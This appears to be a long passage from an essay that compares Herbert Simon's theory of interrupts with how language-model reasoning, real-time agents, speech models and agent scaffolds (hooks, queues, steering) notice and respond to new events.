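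Some uses of "wait" do not even set aside a subroutine. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of the word by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the model usually says "wait" when it starts to reconsider its current approach. After the jump, it has already reached its solution, and a phrase such as "Wait, but let me double-check" begins a final check. Since that check starts after the previous step has finished, only the earlier uses might count as interrupts.

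### Too many interruptions

Changing course can help or harm. Rezazadeh and Davoodi studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model score every line for backtracking, which means retracting a conclusion, redoing a derivation or abandoning an approach. They counted a line as a backtrack if its score passed a threshold, and tried several thresholds.

At moderate thresholds, between 93 and 96 per cent of the correct traces on the 2024 problems contained at least one backtrack, so backtracking is not in itself a sign of failure. The first backtrack tended to come after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. The main difference was in the last twentieth of a trace, where 4 to 5 per cent of lines were backtracks if the answer was correct and 21 to 25 per cent if it was wrong.

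Backtracks in wrong traces also came in clusters. Rezazadeh and Davoodi put two backtracks in the same burst if they started no more than 500 words apart. On the 2024 problems, correct traces averaged fewer than two bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces averaged almost five. Eleven other combinations of model and test set showed the same general pattern.

Simon explained disorganised behaviour as the result of continual interruption. A burst of backtracks may be an example, in which another doubt interrupts each attempt to repair an error. But the figures don't prove that the bursts cause wrong answers. They combine easy and hard problems, and a hard problem could cause both a burst and a wrong answer.

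*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls the abandonment of promising approaches "underthinking". In one example, a single solution by QwQ-32B-Preview contained 25 separate lines of thought, often introduced by words such as "alternatively". Models switched approaches more often on harder problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) used a threshold of 100 tokens to identify premature switches and found more of them in wrong answers than in correct ones. At the speeds in the table, generating 100 tokens takes one to two and a half seconds.

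When a model leaves a promising approach after a few sentences, the switch is hard to classify. It is more like preemption than Simon's discouragement, because the model has not tried its methods. But there may have been no signal worth responding to, in which case the switch is a false alarm.

False alarms can waste tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) follows a single trace with 17 uses of "Wait". The first two helped correct the model's reading of an unfamiliar mathematical symbol. The twelfth reopened a step the model had already confirmed, and about 700 tokens of fruitless work followed.

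Training can reduce unnecessary switching. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find a line of thought that can lead to the correct answer, then switch away from it many times. Its method trains them to persist with promising approaches at the points where they might switch. This is similar to the practice that made Simon's cyclist break off less often, and it partly meets the test for learning. But the model learns only during training. Its weights stay the same while it solves problems for users, so a false alarm in one conversation does not make it steadier in the next.

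### Can one stream keep watch on itself?

Simon allowed for a single processor that switches rapidly between working on a task and checking for anything that should interrupt it. A language model's generation loop is fast enough to do this, and any new token could begin a correction.

A model can still miss a problem it has the opportunity to notice. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty can lead to a correction once the model writes it down, but has no effect before then, because each new token depends only on the tokens before it. The claim that unwritten uncertainty has no effect is too strong, because later passes can also use intermediate results in the cache, which may carry traces of uncertainty that never reached the text. But written doubt is at least much easier for later passes to use.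 On this view, a "Wait" helps trigger the interruption as well as reporting the doubt.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) supports the distinction. The experimenters inserted expressions of uncertainty into unfinished reasoning and counted how often the continuation contained words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate". Across conditions, the rate ranged from 3.8 to 46.7 per cent for a Qwen model and from 17.3 to 92.3 per cent for a Llama model. Of 100 matches checked by hand, 94 were genuine corrections or recalculations. The models responded strongly to doubt that someone else had supplied, but they were poor at monitoring their own work.

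Models have some ability to catch errors in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning, and the models often still reached the correct answer. In the Hensel's lemma trace, the model also found the contradiction without help.

A more basic objection is that checking may be part of the model's task. For Simon's practised cyclist, keeping upright is part of riding and seldom a reason to interrupt it. The same may be true of a model that checks its algebra as it goes, since solving the problem includes getting the algebra right. Such routine checking becomes noticing, in the sense of the second test, only when it finds something that makes the model set aside what it was doing, as the contradiction with the lemma did.

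A single stream can therefore count as noticing by time-sharing, but only unreliably and only for problems it can detect from its own text. During uninterrupted generation, the only new tokens are the model's own. If the user's warning about the failing drive is still queued in the scaffold, the model won't find it however often it checks its reasoning.

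## Does anything keep watch while the model is busy?

A model can only respond to what reaches its input. To respond to an outside event in the middle of a task, an agent needs a process that takes in new information while the model is generating. Most agents lack one because the usual scaffold holds new information until the model has finished reasoning and chosen an action. Turn-taking voice assistants have the same problem. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports one AI company's complaint that while such a model is talking, "its perception freezes".

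The gap is harmless if nothing relevant changes during it. A mathematics problem is the same after an hour's thought, and so is a file that nobody else is editing. Most tests for agents also use an environment that changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that never checked for changes while thinking could still get full marks.

### Games that don't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that keep running while the model reasons. Each step lasts a fixed time, and if the agent has not chosen an action by the end, the game applies a default one. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, and the snake goes straight by default. In Overcooked, it makes onion soup with a scripted partner and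 stands still by default.

Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the computer's speed. They allowed from 32,000 tokens per step in the easiest setting down to 4,000 in the hardest. The models they used took about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the shortest step lasted about three minutes, which is longer than "real time" usually suggests.

Two simple agents failed in opposite ways. The planner, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a series of moves. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 at the gentlest setting to 0.05 at the harshest. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about the position from step 1 when the game had reached step 3. The reactive agent, DeepSeek-V3 without long reasoning, answered within each step and scored 0.39 at all speeds. In the same game, it headed for the nearest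 apple and crashed three moves later because it had not looked ahead.

Cutting off the planner's reasoning at a fixed limit did even worse, averaging 0.01. Unlike a search stopped by Simon's impatience mechanism, a half-finished reasoning trace often contains no usable move.

### AgileThinker: a planner and a lookout

AgileThinker, Wen and colleagues' design, runs both models, one in a planning thread and the other in a reactive thread. The planning thread reasons continuously. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread receives the latest observation and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. In the Snake game, the planner's unfinished reasoning already showed that the nearest apple led to a trap, so AgileThinker went for a safer one.

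The pair's average fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose. These are the scores for each game at medium difficulty:

| Game | Planner, 32,000 tokens | Planner, 4,000 | Reactive agent, any speed | Pair, 32,000 | Pair, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

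With 32,000 tokens per step, the planner alone did better than the pair in Freeway and Snake, presumably because it had time to finish its reasoning. In the fastest games of Snake, the reactive agent alone did slightly better than the pair, possibly because the planner's advice was out of date by the time it arrived. On harder versions of the games, the pair had a clear lead. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones, while the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

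AgileThinker monitors the game while it plans, but nothing that happens in the game ever interrupts the planner. The reactive thread can overrule a plan, but the planner keeps working from the position it started with. AgileThinker also has no measure of urgency, since the reactive thread runs at the end of every step whether or not anything has happened.

Wen and colleagues also tested a version for people with less computing power, in which the two threads take turns instead of running in parallel. It scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 for the parallel version. This supports Simon's claim that a single processor can keep watch by switching between jobs, although his phrase "high-frequency time sharing" hardly describes a switch every few minutes. The planner in this version stops and resumes on a schedule, which is a form of time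 allocation that works for needs that grow gradually, such as thirst, but not for sudden threats, such as hawks.

### AsyncLLM: a probe that wakes a thinker

AsyncLLM, the system that Yakushev and colleagues built, comes closer to an interrupt because one process looks for signals and another responds to them. It runs several copies of the same model at once, each with its own job. In an agent that watches video, a copy called the probe receives the two latest frames and answers a yes-or-no question about whether they show an event worth describing. This takes a single forward pass over a short prepared text, about 26 milliseconds in one timing test. The software keeps a running average *m* of the probability *p* of a "yes", and alerts a background thinker when the average crosses a threshold. In the usual form of such an average, with the weight of 0.8 that they chose,

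mₜ = 0.8mₜ₋₁ + 0.2pₜ

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the average starts at 0. If the probe is certain of an event in every frame from then on, the average rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the thinker gets the alert at the fourth frame. Averaging keeps flickers and mistakes from interrupting the thinker, but it also means that a single startling frame, the sort of sudden stimulus Simon wrote most about, can't trigger an alert.

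The copies communicate by sharing memory. Each copy writes its intermediate results into its own block of the cache, which the others can read directly, so the probe can use a sentence that the thinker has only half written. If the copies sent each other text instead, each would have to process the others' words again whenever the text changed.

Sharing is awkward because the blocks have no fixed order. The thinker may need the observations before its own notes, and another copy may need them the other way round. In the layers that keep a state of fixed size, each token changes the state S to SA + B. Two tokens in a row give

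S₂ = (S₀A₁ + B₁)A₂ + B₂ = S₀(A₁A₂) + (B₁A₂ + B₂)

This has the same form as the rule for one token, so the software can summarise a block of any length as one pair of matrices. For example, with ordinary numbers in place of the matrices, the block of observations might turn S into 0.5S + 3, and the block of notes might turn S into 0.2S + 1. A copy that reads the observations first then ends with 0.2(0.5S + 3) + 1 = 0.1S + 1.6, and one that reads the notes first ends with 0.5(0.2S + 1) + 3 = 0.1S + 3.5. Either order takes two short calculations, and the software doesn't have to process the tokens again.

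Attention layers need a different method. These models mark a token's position by rotating some of its numbers, and only the difference between two tokens' rotation angles affects the result. When a block moves, the software rotates the new token's numbers instead of the block's.

A model can therefore keep watch while it works with little loss of speed. On one chip, a model with 9 billion parameters generated 106 tokens a second in a single stream and 192 in two, so each of the two streams ran about 9 per cent slower than one stream alone. The robot that stopped on every trip to look at a door was delayed much more.

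### Doom and the server logs

Yakushev and colleagues began with the simplest case, a single update that arrives while the model is reasoning. They gave a model an incomplete mathematics problem and supplied the missing detail later, or replaced a faulty picture with the correct one and told the model it had changed. The models could revise reasoning they had already begun. Accuracy fell when the update came late, especially for pictures, where it sometimes arrived after the model had answered.

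Yakushev and colleagues then tested two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A background thinker set a course of action, such as turning right until the player was aiming at the rightmost enemy, and a faster routine translated it into moves frame by frame. Over 100 episodes, this agent acted with much less delay than one that wrote a short paragraph of reasoning before each move, and it still earned the higher rewards that reasoning brought. They present this as a demonstration of a basic ability, not as strong play.

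The most informative test used logs from running software. The agent had to detect problems such as memory leaks in 34 cases, with the log arriving in pieces of up to a second. The results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were:

| Agent | Cases correct | Accuracy | Forward passes | Share of events before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 21 | 61.8% | 8,452 | 100% |
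| May answer after any piece | 16 | 47.1% | 6,641 | 59% |
| May skip pieces | 9 | 26.5% | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55.9% | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered after about half the log, used fewer than half the passes, and lost two of 34 cases. A difference of two could be chance, but the smaller model also lost two, going from 16 to 14. The single-stream agent that skipped parts of the log never processed them. It used about as few passes as AsyncLLM but got only nine cases right, so speed alone does not explain the result.

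AsyncLLM saves time rather than work. Yakushev and colleagues counted tokens that two copies generate side by side as one pass, and AsyncLLM had two copies active on average, so it generated perhaps 7,900 tokens, nearly as many as the slowest agent. The time saved is still worthwhile for somebody whose server is running out of memory.

At first the larger model reasoned at length about irrelevant oddities in the logs, fell behind the incoming events and got fewer than 10 per cent of the cases right. The researchers fixed this by adding a paragraph to the prompt, for both AsyncLLM and its rivals, that restricted the model to problems with resources and limited its reasoning. People therefore set this filter's threshold in advance, in English, whereas Beaudoin and Sloman's nursemaid adjusted its own.

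It is less clear that anything in these tests was interrupted. A correction to a mathematics problem can make the model abandon its current line of thought, which is preemption of a subroutine. But the agent that reads logs has no other job, so its probe's signals only give the thinker more of the work it already had. A better test would have the agent write a long report while the server runs, and measure whether a memory leak could make it stop writing.

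AsyncLLM does not learn from experience in these tests. In a separate trial, Yakushev and colleagues showed an agent its Doom score and let it rewrite its own code, including the routines that watch and respond. Such rewriting would meet Simon's condition for learning if it worked consistently. Early results were good in the scenario about gathering health packs but poor in the one with a corridor full of enemies.

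### Learning to think against the clock

A lookout and a thinker can also be the same model. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained one model to reason, receive news and act in a single stream. They start from a comparison of two loops:

| Synchronous loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|
| Give the model the current state. | Give the model the current state. |
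| Wait until it has finished reasoning and chosen an action. | Wait while it generates Δ tokens. |
| Apply the action. | Apply the action if there is one. Otherwise do nothing. |
| Update the world and repeat. | Update the world in either case and repeat. |

The interval Δ sets the time pressure. If it is long enough for the model always to finish, the two loops are the same.

The real-time loop alone isn't enough, because a model that is still reasoning may be working from an old state. Schneider and colleagues therefore insert each new state into the model's context as soon as it exists, even if the model hasn't finished reasoning. In their example from the game Frogger, a model is about to move its frog forward when a new observation shows a car approaching, and the model changes its plan.

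They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Frogger and Snake. The training started at a leisurely 1,600 tokens per update, and after every 40 of its 640 steps the interval shrank by a constant factor. For a final interval of 50 tokens, the factor is

(50/1,600)^(40/640) ≈ 0.805

so the interval shrank by about a fifth each time and was down to 283 tokens halfway through. At 10 milliseconds per token, 50 tokens take half a second, which is far closer to the speed of a real emergency than AgileThinker's three minutes.

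Schneider and colleagues added their methods one at a time and measured the reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum:

| Training | Familiar tasks, Δ = 200 | 100 | 50 | New task, Δ = 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous loop | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time loop | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
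| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The third row concerns noticing. With 200 tokens between updates, receiving new states during reasoning raised the model's reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. With 100 tokens, it added only 0.03, presumably because the model had too little time to use what it noticed. New states may contribute more in the final model, which had learned to be quicker, but the table can't show this because the researchers never tested that model without them.

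As the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, the fully trained model lost 18 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on new ones. A model from the synchronous loop lost at least 97 per cent on both. AgileThinker lost 60 per cent on familiar tasks and 52 per cent on new ones, and its rewards were low to begin with. These results don't settle which design is better, because AgileThinker was tested here on a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained under time pressure, whereas Wen and colleagues had used much larger models and far longer steps.

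How the agents lost is more revealing than the totals. In a round trip across the road in Frogger, at 50 tokens per update, the model from the synchronous loop never made a bad move but lost every game because a car hit it while it was thinking, much as the animal with a queue died while digging. Another method, which forced the model to act within each interval, never lost that way but made a fatal move in 76 per cent of games. The model with full training won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent by waiting too long and lost 12 per cent by moving badly.

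This training rewards both of Simon's kinds of learning, since noticing a car brings no reward unless the frog also gets out of the way. But Schneider and colleagues did not measure how often a new state made the model drop a line of thought, or whether the model became more selective with practice, as Simon's cyclist did by breaking off the conversation less and less. The model also stops learning when the training ends.

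Simon also linked excessive time pressure to hasty responses and even neurosis, and here the parallel with language models is closer. At 100 tokens per update, models that faced full pressure from the start scored 0.57 on familiar tasks, against 0.90 for those that began slowly. Schneider and colleagues think models learn brittle habits from early pressure. Simon's general point about learning seems to hold for these models, though the term "neurosis" doesn't fit them.

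### Listening while speaking

Simon pointed out that a person who is talking also watches the listeners' faces. Speech models have had to develop a similar ability because people often interrupt voice assistants. Older assistants use a separate detector that responds to the sound of a voice and can't easily tell an objection from an encouraging "mm-hmm".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexSLA*, gave both jobs to one model. Every 160 milliseconds, it takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of its own. It also has a separate text channel for labels and tool calls. Urgency here depends on what the user's words mean, not how loud they are. If the user says, "You are right", the model labels this as feedback and keeps speaking. If the user continues, "but the project schedule is tight", the model labels it as an interruption and stops speaking.

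In a test with 300 interruptions, Zhang and colleagues' model stopped correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, after an average of 0.40 seconds. The best OpenAI voice model scored 79.0 per cent and the best Google one 63.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues designed the test themselves and had trained their model on about 36,000 hours of pauses, feedback and interruptions, so some of its lead may come from training on the same kind of task. They also report 98.3 per cent on feedback, against at most 40 per cent for the other systems, but their account of how they scored those systems on feedback is inconsistent.

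The model can interrupt its own speech but not its tool calls. Those go into a queue, at up to ten tokens per slice, and each waits for the one before it to finish. The wait is usually short. A 35-token call takes four slices, or 0.64 seconds. Still, this is a strange limitation in a system meant to control cars and homes, where an urgent command might well be a tool call.

After an interruption, a model also needs a record of where it was. Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did I Just Say?* that models generate speech faster than a loudspeaker plays it. Suppose an assistant is reading out five bus stops, and after the third the user asks, "Is that one near the museum?" The model has already generated all five, so its record points to the wrong stop, as if the PDP-11/40 had saved the address of an instruction it had not yet reached. Zhou and colleagues feed the speech that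 the user has actually heard back into the model. With this change, its replies fit the last completed item more often than other models' replies did.

Most of these models abandon what they were saying when interrupted. The model in the *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), for example, produces a special token when it detects an interruption, stops speaking and starts to listen. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) uses a test that records whether an interrupted model answers the new remark or ignores it and continues its old answer. The test has no separate category for a model that answers the remark and then returns to its old answer, as people often do.

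Speech systems now also divide the work between a fast model and a slow one. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026 pass hard questions to a reasoning model in the background and keep talking. This resembles AgileThinker, but in conversation instead of a game.

### Agents that cut each other short

In all these designs, the signal comes from the world or a user. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) instead lets one agent interrupt another. The speaking agent sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens, and after each chunk the listener generates a single token, yes or no, to indicate whether to interrupt.

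Models that had only instructions to guide them were bad at choosing when to interrupt. When agents arranged meetings, the listener interrupted after the first chunk 87.6 per cent of the time, although a typical message had almost four chunks. The listener then lacked information it needed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In a guessing game, a listener often rated its understanding as good or full when its guess was wrong.

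The researchers therefore trained the listener on estimates of what an interruption was worth. They cut a message off after each chunk, simulated the rest of the conversation and compared the average result with that of the full message. An interruption counted as good if

change in total tokens < 0 and change in task performance ≥ 0

The proof that interrupting can't hurt assumes that an agent already knows the value of stopping and of continuing. This method roughly estimates both by trying them. After training, the agents used 32.2 per cent fewer tokens than agents that always let each other finish, with similar or better results. When three agents could all interrupt each other, the average message shrank from 103 tokens to 64, but the number of messages rose from 13 to 20, which offset much of the saving.

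The study also puts a price on checking. A message of L tokens in chunks of *c* tokens requires L/c checks, at one token each. An interruption saves at least one chunk, so even in the worst case it pays for the checks if

L/c < c, or c > √L

With chunks of 16 tokens, this holds for messages of up to 256.

The listener learns when to stop the speaker mid-message, but it usually breaks in because it has heard enough. This is closer to satisficing than to responding to an emergency, except that another agent decides what is good enough. An agent that broke in to report a fire would be a better example of Simon's interrupt, but the training would teach it to do so only if a fire affected the score.

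### The designs and the six tests

None of these studies uses Simon's theory, so the verdicts below apply his criteria to their designs.

| Design | Task under way | Noticing alongside | Measure of urgency | Preemption | Response, then drop or resume | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgileThinker | Yes | Yes | No | No, except on schedule in the version that takes turns | Partly: it can overrule a plan | No |
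| AsyncLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes, a threshold | Partly: news can redirect reasoning | Yes, within the same job | Only in an unreliable trial |
| Real-time reasoning training | Yes | Yes, in one stream | Only what the model has learned implicitly | Partly: news can redirect reasoning | Yes, within the same game | During training |
| DuplexSLA | Yes | Yes | Yes, from meaning | Yes for speech, no for tool calls | Yes, it drops its speech | During training |
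| Learned interruption between agents | Yes | Yes, by the listener | Expected benefit, not urgency | Yes, though usually because the message has done its job | Yes, the speaker drops its message | During training |

DuplexSLA comes closest to an interrupt system, but it works in conversation, where the only thing to stop is the model's own voice. An agent that acts on the world also needs a way to stop commands that are already running. Suppose the agent copying photographs had a probe to read the backup drive's error log. The probe could detect the failing drive while the copying command ran, and a background thinker could conclude within seconds that the copying should stop, but only the scaffold could end the command.

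## Event handlers, tool callbacks and timeouts in agent software

The scaffold is ordinary software, so it can stop a running command as quickly as any other program can. Whether it does depends on the mechanisms its programmers gave it. Programmers sometimes call these mechanisms interrupts, but many belong to other categories in Simon's paper. To classify a mechanism, we need to know what detects the event, who decided how much the event matters, when the model is informed, and what then happens to the task already under way.

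### Timeouts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users attach their own programs, called hooks, to events. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists time limits for most of them. The default is 600 seconds for a hook that runs a command, 30 for one that asks a language model a question, and 60 for one that sends a second agent to investigate. Claude Code cancels a hook that reaches its limit.

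A hook's timeout is an example of Simon's impatience, a form of goal termination. A programmer sets the time limit in advance, and a clock detects when it is reached. The limit is part of the hook's own task and is unrelated to any other need. The main difference is that Simon's impatient search returns the best option it has found, whereas a cancelled command may return nothing useful.

A timeout fits our definition of preemption only at the level of the processor, which the operating system takes away from an unfinished command. The agent gives up on just that step and returns to the goal the step was meant to serve.

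A timer can be an interrupt if it measures a need outside the current task and can stop that task. A watchdog, which is a timer that a program has to keep resetting to avoid losing control to something else, can meet both conditions. Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse while writing a long report on last year's harvest. If it has not read the thermometer for ten minutes, a watchdog stops the report and makes it take a reading. The watchdog measures the time since the last reading, not the time spent on the report. Thirst works the same way in Simon's system of drives.

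### Wake-ups, queues and returning subroutines

Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists a tool that lets Claude, the model in Claude Code, schedule a prompt to run later, either once or at regular intervals. This is time allocation, because the model or the user sets the time beforehand and the clock detects only that it has arrived. If the agent is idle by then, the prompt does not displace any other task.

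Claude can also choose when to make each check in a repeated job, depending on the task, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). This is more flexible than a fixed schedule, but Claude still has to guess when something will happen. If a program usually takes 20 minutes to build and Claude schedules its check for then, a build that fails after one minute goes unnoticed for another 19 minutes.

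GitHub's software development kit for Copilot, its programming assistant, queues messages by default, in what it calls "enqueue" mode. Each message waits for the current turn to end and then starts a new one, in order of arrival. The software receives messages while the agent is working but doesn't rank them by urgency, so a warning about a failing drive waits behind an earlier request to fix some tests. Simon thought queuing was safe only if each goal arises long enough before its deadline, and a user often can't tell how long an agent's turn will last.

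OpenClaw, an agent program that people can message through apps such as Telegram, has a similar mode. Another mode, "collect", holds compatible messages until the current work ends and then handles them together in a single turn. This is also queuing, but as with Simon's gentleman at dinner, one activity serves several goals.

A tool result that the agent was waiting for is the return of a subroutine. A callback may notify the scaffold that the tool has finished, and the scaffold then calls the model again. The same thing happens in Simon's walking program when the routine for one block ends and the larger program moves on to the intersection. The agent does not set the task aside to handle the result, because the task could not continue without it.

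If the copying command returns a list of disk errors, however, the model may abandon the whole backup. In that case the agent has noticed the problem by polling, and how late it notices depends on how long the tool call takes.

### Hooks: checkpoints and watchers

A hook is a callback, since the user supplies the code in advance for Claude Code to run when an event occurs. Most of the 33 kinds of event are points the agent reaches as it works, such as the start of a session or the end of a tool call.

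Anthropic illustrates hooks with a script that blocks destructive commands. In the example, Claude produces a tool call that would delete a folder and its contents. Before running the call, Claude Code checks whether the call uses the command line and whether the command is a deletion. Because both are true, it runs the user's script. The script finds the option that deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation, so it denies permission. Claude Code then blocks the call and gives Claude the reason.

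This blocks an action at a checkpoint rather than interrupting the agent. The script runs only when the agent reaches a tool call, so it would detect nothing during an hour of reasoning. It resembles the walker's regular check for the end of the block. The user wrote the rule, the model receives a refusal instead of a result, and the old task continues.

Another hook runs when Claude is about to finish its turn. For example, it might have a second model check that all the tests pass. If they do not, Claude Code gives Claude the reason as its next instruction, and the turn continues. This is nearly the reverse of an interrupt because it prevents a task from ending. In Simon's terms, it raises the standard for "well enough". If the second model judges the condition impossible to satisfy, Claude Code lets the turn end, much as a search ends through discouragement.

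These hooks make Claude wait, but a user can have others run in the background. For instance, a test suite can start whenever Claude writes a file and run while Claude keeps working, so noticing happens in parallel with the task. Normally, though, Claude Code holds the results until the next conversation turn or, if the session is idle, until the user next does something. This delay limits how useful background hooks are in an emergency.

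One kind of background hook can wake Claude by ending with exit code 2. An exit code is a number a program returns when it ends, usually to indicate whether it succeeded. Claude Code responds to the 2 by waking Claude immediately, even in an idle session, and showing it the hook's error message. Whoever writes the script decides which events warrant exit code 2, so urgency has only two levels. Waking an idle model is not an interrupt, because there is no task to set aside. If Claude is busy, the message presumably reaches it at the next model call and can redirect the work.

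Claude can also set up its own watcher. With the Monitor tool, it writes a small script that runs in the background, and it receives each line the script prints as a message. Anthropic presents this as a replacement for polling, in which a loop keeps the turn open and checks repeatedly.

Suppose Claude is copying photographs to a backup drive. It starts the copying command in the background and sets up a monitor script that prints a line when the first write error appears in the drive's error log. Claude receives the line and can run another command to stop the copying, perhaps within seconds. This solves the problem of the failing drive only because Claude prepared for it. If Claude had started the copying as an ordinary tool call, it would still have been waiting for the result when the monitor reported the error.

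Here the filter is the monitor's script, which the agent writes. The script stays the same until Claude replaces it, unlike the nursemaid's threshold, which adjusted itself.

### Steering

With steering, a person usually notices the need to interrupt, and the scaffold has to get their message to the model. In Copilot's "immediate" mode, the scaffold holds the message and adds it to the conversation just before the next model call. If a tool is running, the message waits for it to finish. If the turn ends first, the message goes to the front of the ordinary queue, but it can no longer change the work it was about.

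OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a method for the GPT-6 family that can also cut the model's output short. The server that runs the model divides each response into output items, such as a message or a tool call. After accepting a steering message, it lets the current item finish, along with any tool already running on OpenAI's side. It then ends the response before the model produces any further items, marks it as incomplete because of steering, and starts another with the user's message in its input. This is a form of preemption in which the server waits for the current output item to finish, as the PDP-11/40 waits for the current instruction.

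In OpenAI's system, a steering message does not cancel tools that have started or undo earlier actions. If the model has requested a tool that runs on the customer's own system, or needs a person's approval, the message waits for the tool's result or the person's decision. Until then, the message exists only on the current connection and can be lost if that connection breaks. The data processor that Thompson, Perkins and colleagues patented in 1966 protected blocked interrupts better.

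OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how the software handles a user's message that arrives after the model has requested several tool calls at once. Suppose the model has requested calls to copy the photographs, compare the two lists of files and delete the originals, in that order. If the user's warning arrives during the copying, OpenClaw lets the copying finish, skips the other two calls and gives the model the warning, so the originals are not deleted.

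For each skipped call, OpenClaw inserts a result marking the tool as not run. The model therefore has an accurate record of which calls ran, and it can request the skipped ones again if they are still needed. OpenClaw never skips the first call in a sequence, so a stream of messages can't completely prevent the agent from acting, which would be a mild form of thrashing. However, a new message can't stop a dangerous call if that call is first in the sequence, or if OpenClaw launches all the calls in parallel, because it then lets them all finish.

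In OpenClaw, a caller can delay a steering message further by setting a deadline for its delivery. If a tool is still running when the deadline expires, OpenClaw can move the message to the queue for a later turn. The tool keeps running, whereas a watchdog would have stopped it to deliver the message.

OpenClaw has two ways to stop work in progress. Clicking "Send now" on a waiting message stops the running tools if they can stop safely and records that the user interrupted them. The message then reaches the model at its next decision, and the same run continues. In "interrupt" mode, every new message aborts the whole run, and the agent starts on the newest message.

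The following invented timeline compares the methods. The agent starts copying at minute 0, finishes at minute 10, and then compares the lists until minute 12, when the turn ends. The user sends the warning at minute 2 and immediately clicks the "Send now" link if there is one.

| Method | When the model receives the warning | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, "enqueue" | Minute 12 | Copying and comparison both finish |
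| Copilot, "immediate" | Minute 10 | Copying finishes, and the model can change its plan before the comparison |
| OpenAI steering | Minute 10 | Copying finishes, and a new response starts |
| OpenClaw, ordinary steering | Minute 10 | Copying finishes, and OpenClaw skips any later calls the model had already requested in sequence |
| OpenClaw, "Send now" | Soon after minute 2 | Copying stops, and the run continues |
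| OpenClaw, "interrupt" | Soon after minute 2 | The whole run stops |

For a long tool call, the difference between ordinary steering and queuing may be small. Here it is two minutes out of twelve. Steering helps much more when an agent makes many short calls, because a new message can enter after each one.

The sender sets a message's urgency by choosing a mode or clicking a link, and the software delivers the message without interpreting its words. In OpenClaw's "interrupt" mode, even a "thank you" would end a two-hour job. In the ordinary mode, a message asking the agent to stop may sit in the queue while the work goes on. OpenClaw warns that such a request, unlike a separate stop command, doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. The speech model DuplexSLA, by contrast, used the meaning of the user's words to decide whether to stop speaking.

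Messages can also come from other agents. When OpenClaw's agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's completion report arrives in the same way as ordinary steering. A routine report, which may be no more than the return of a subroutine, can therefore make the agent skip calls just as a warning from the user can.

GitHub advises users to steer the agent only to correct it, because many messages in quick succession can make its work worse.

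### Results that arrive in the middle of something else

A tool result can't interrupt a model that has stopped to wait for it. Asynchronous function calling lets the model continue while the tool runs, so the result may arrive in the middle of other work.

Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024), in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, took the idea of interrupts directly from computer hardware. When a tool finishes, their software inserts a notice into the stream of tokens that the model is generating, so the very next token can depend on it. The software masks these notices during some critical stretches of output. The model can also use a trap to pause itself when it needs a result to continue. The researchers fine-tuned models to follow this format, and tasks finished between 1.6 and 5.4 times faster than with ordinary tool calls.

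This mechanism closely resembles the interrupt on the PDP-11/40. It has signals, masking and traps, and it can act between two tokens instead of between two tool calls. But the signals usually announce results that the model requested, much as a subroutine returns to its caller, and a finished web search isn't urgent. The system ranks tool calls by how long they take, with the longest first, which saves time but has nothing to do with danger. Gim and colleagues also discuss interrupts that a user triggers, and a user's warning about the backup drive would fit Simon's theory much better.

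Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) built a system for agents that listen and speak while their tools run. Events move its software between a fixed set of states. These researchers, too, fine-tuned models to work with their system.

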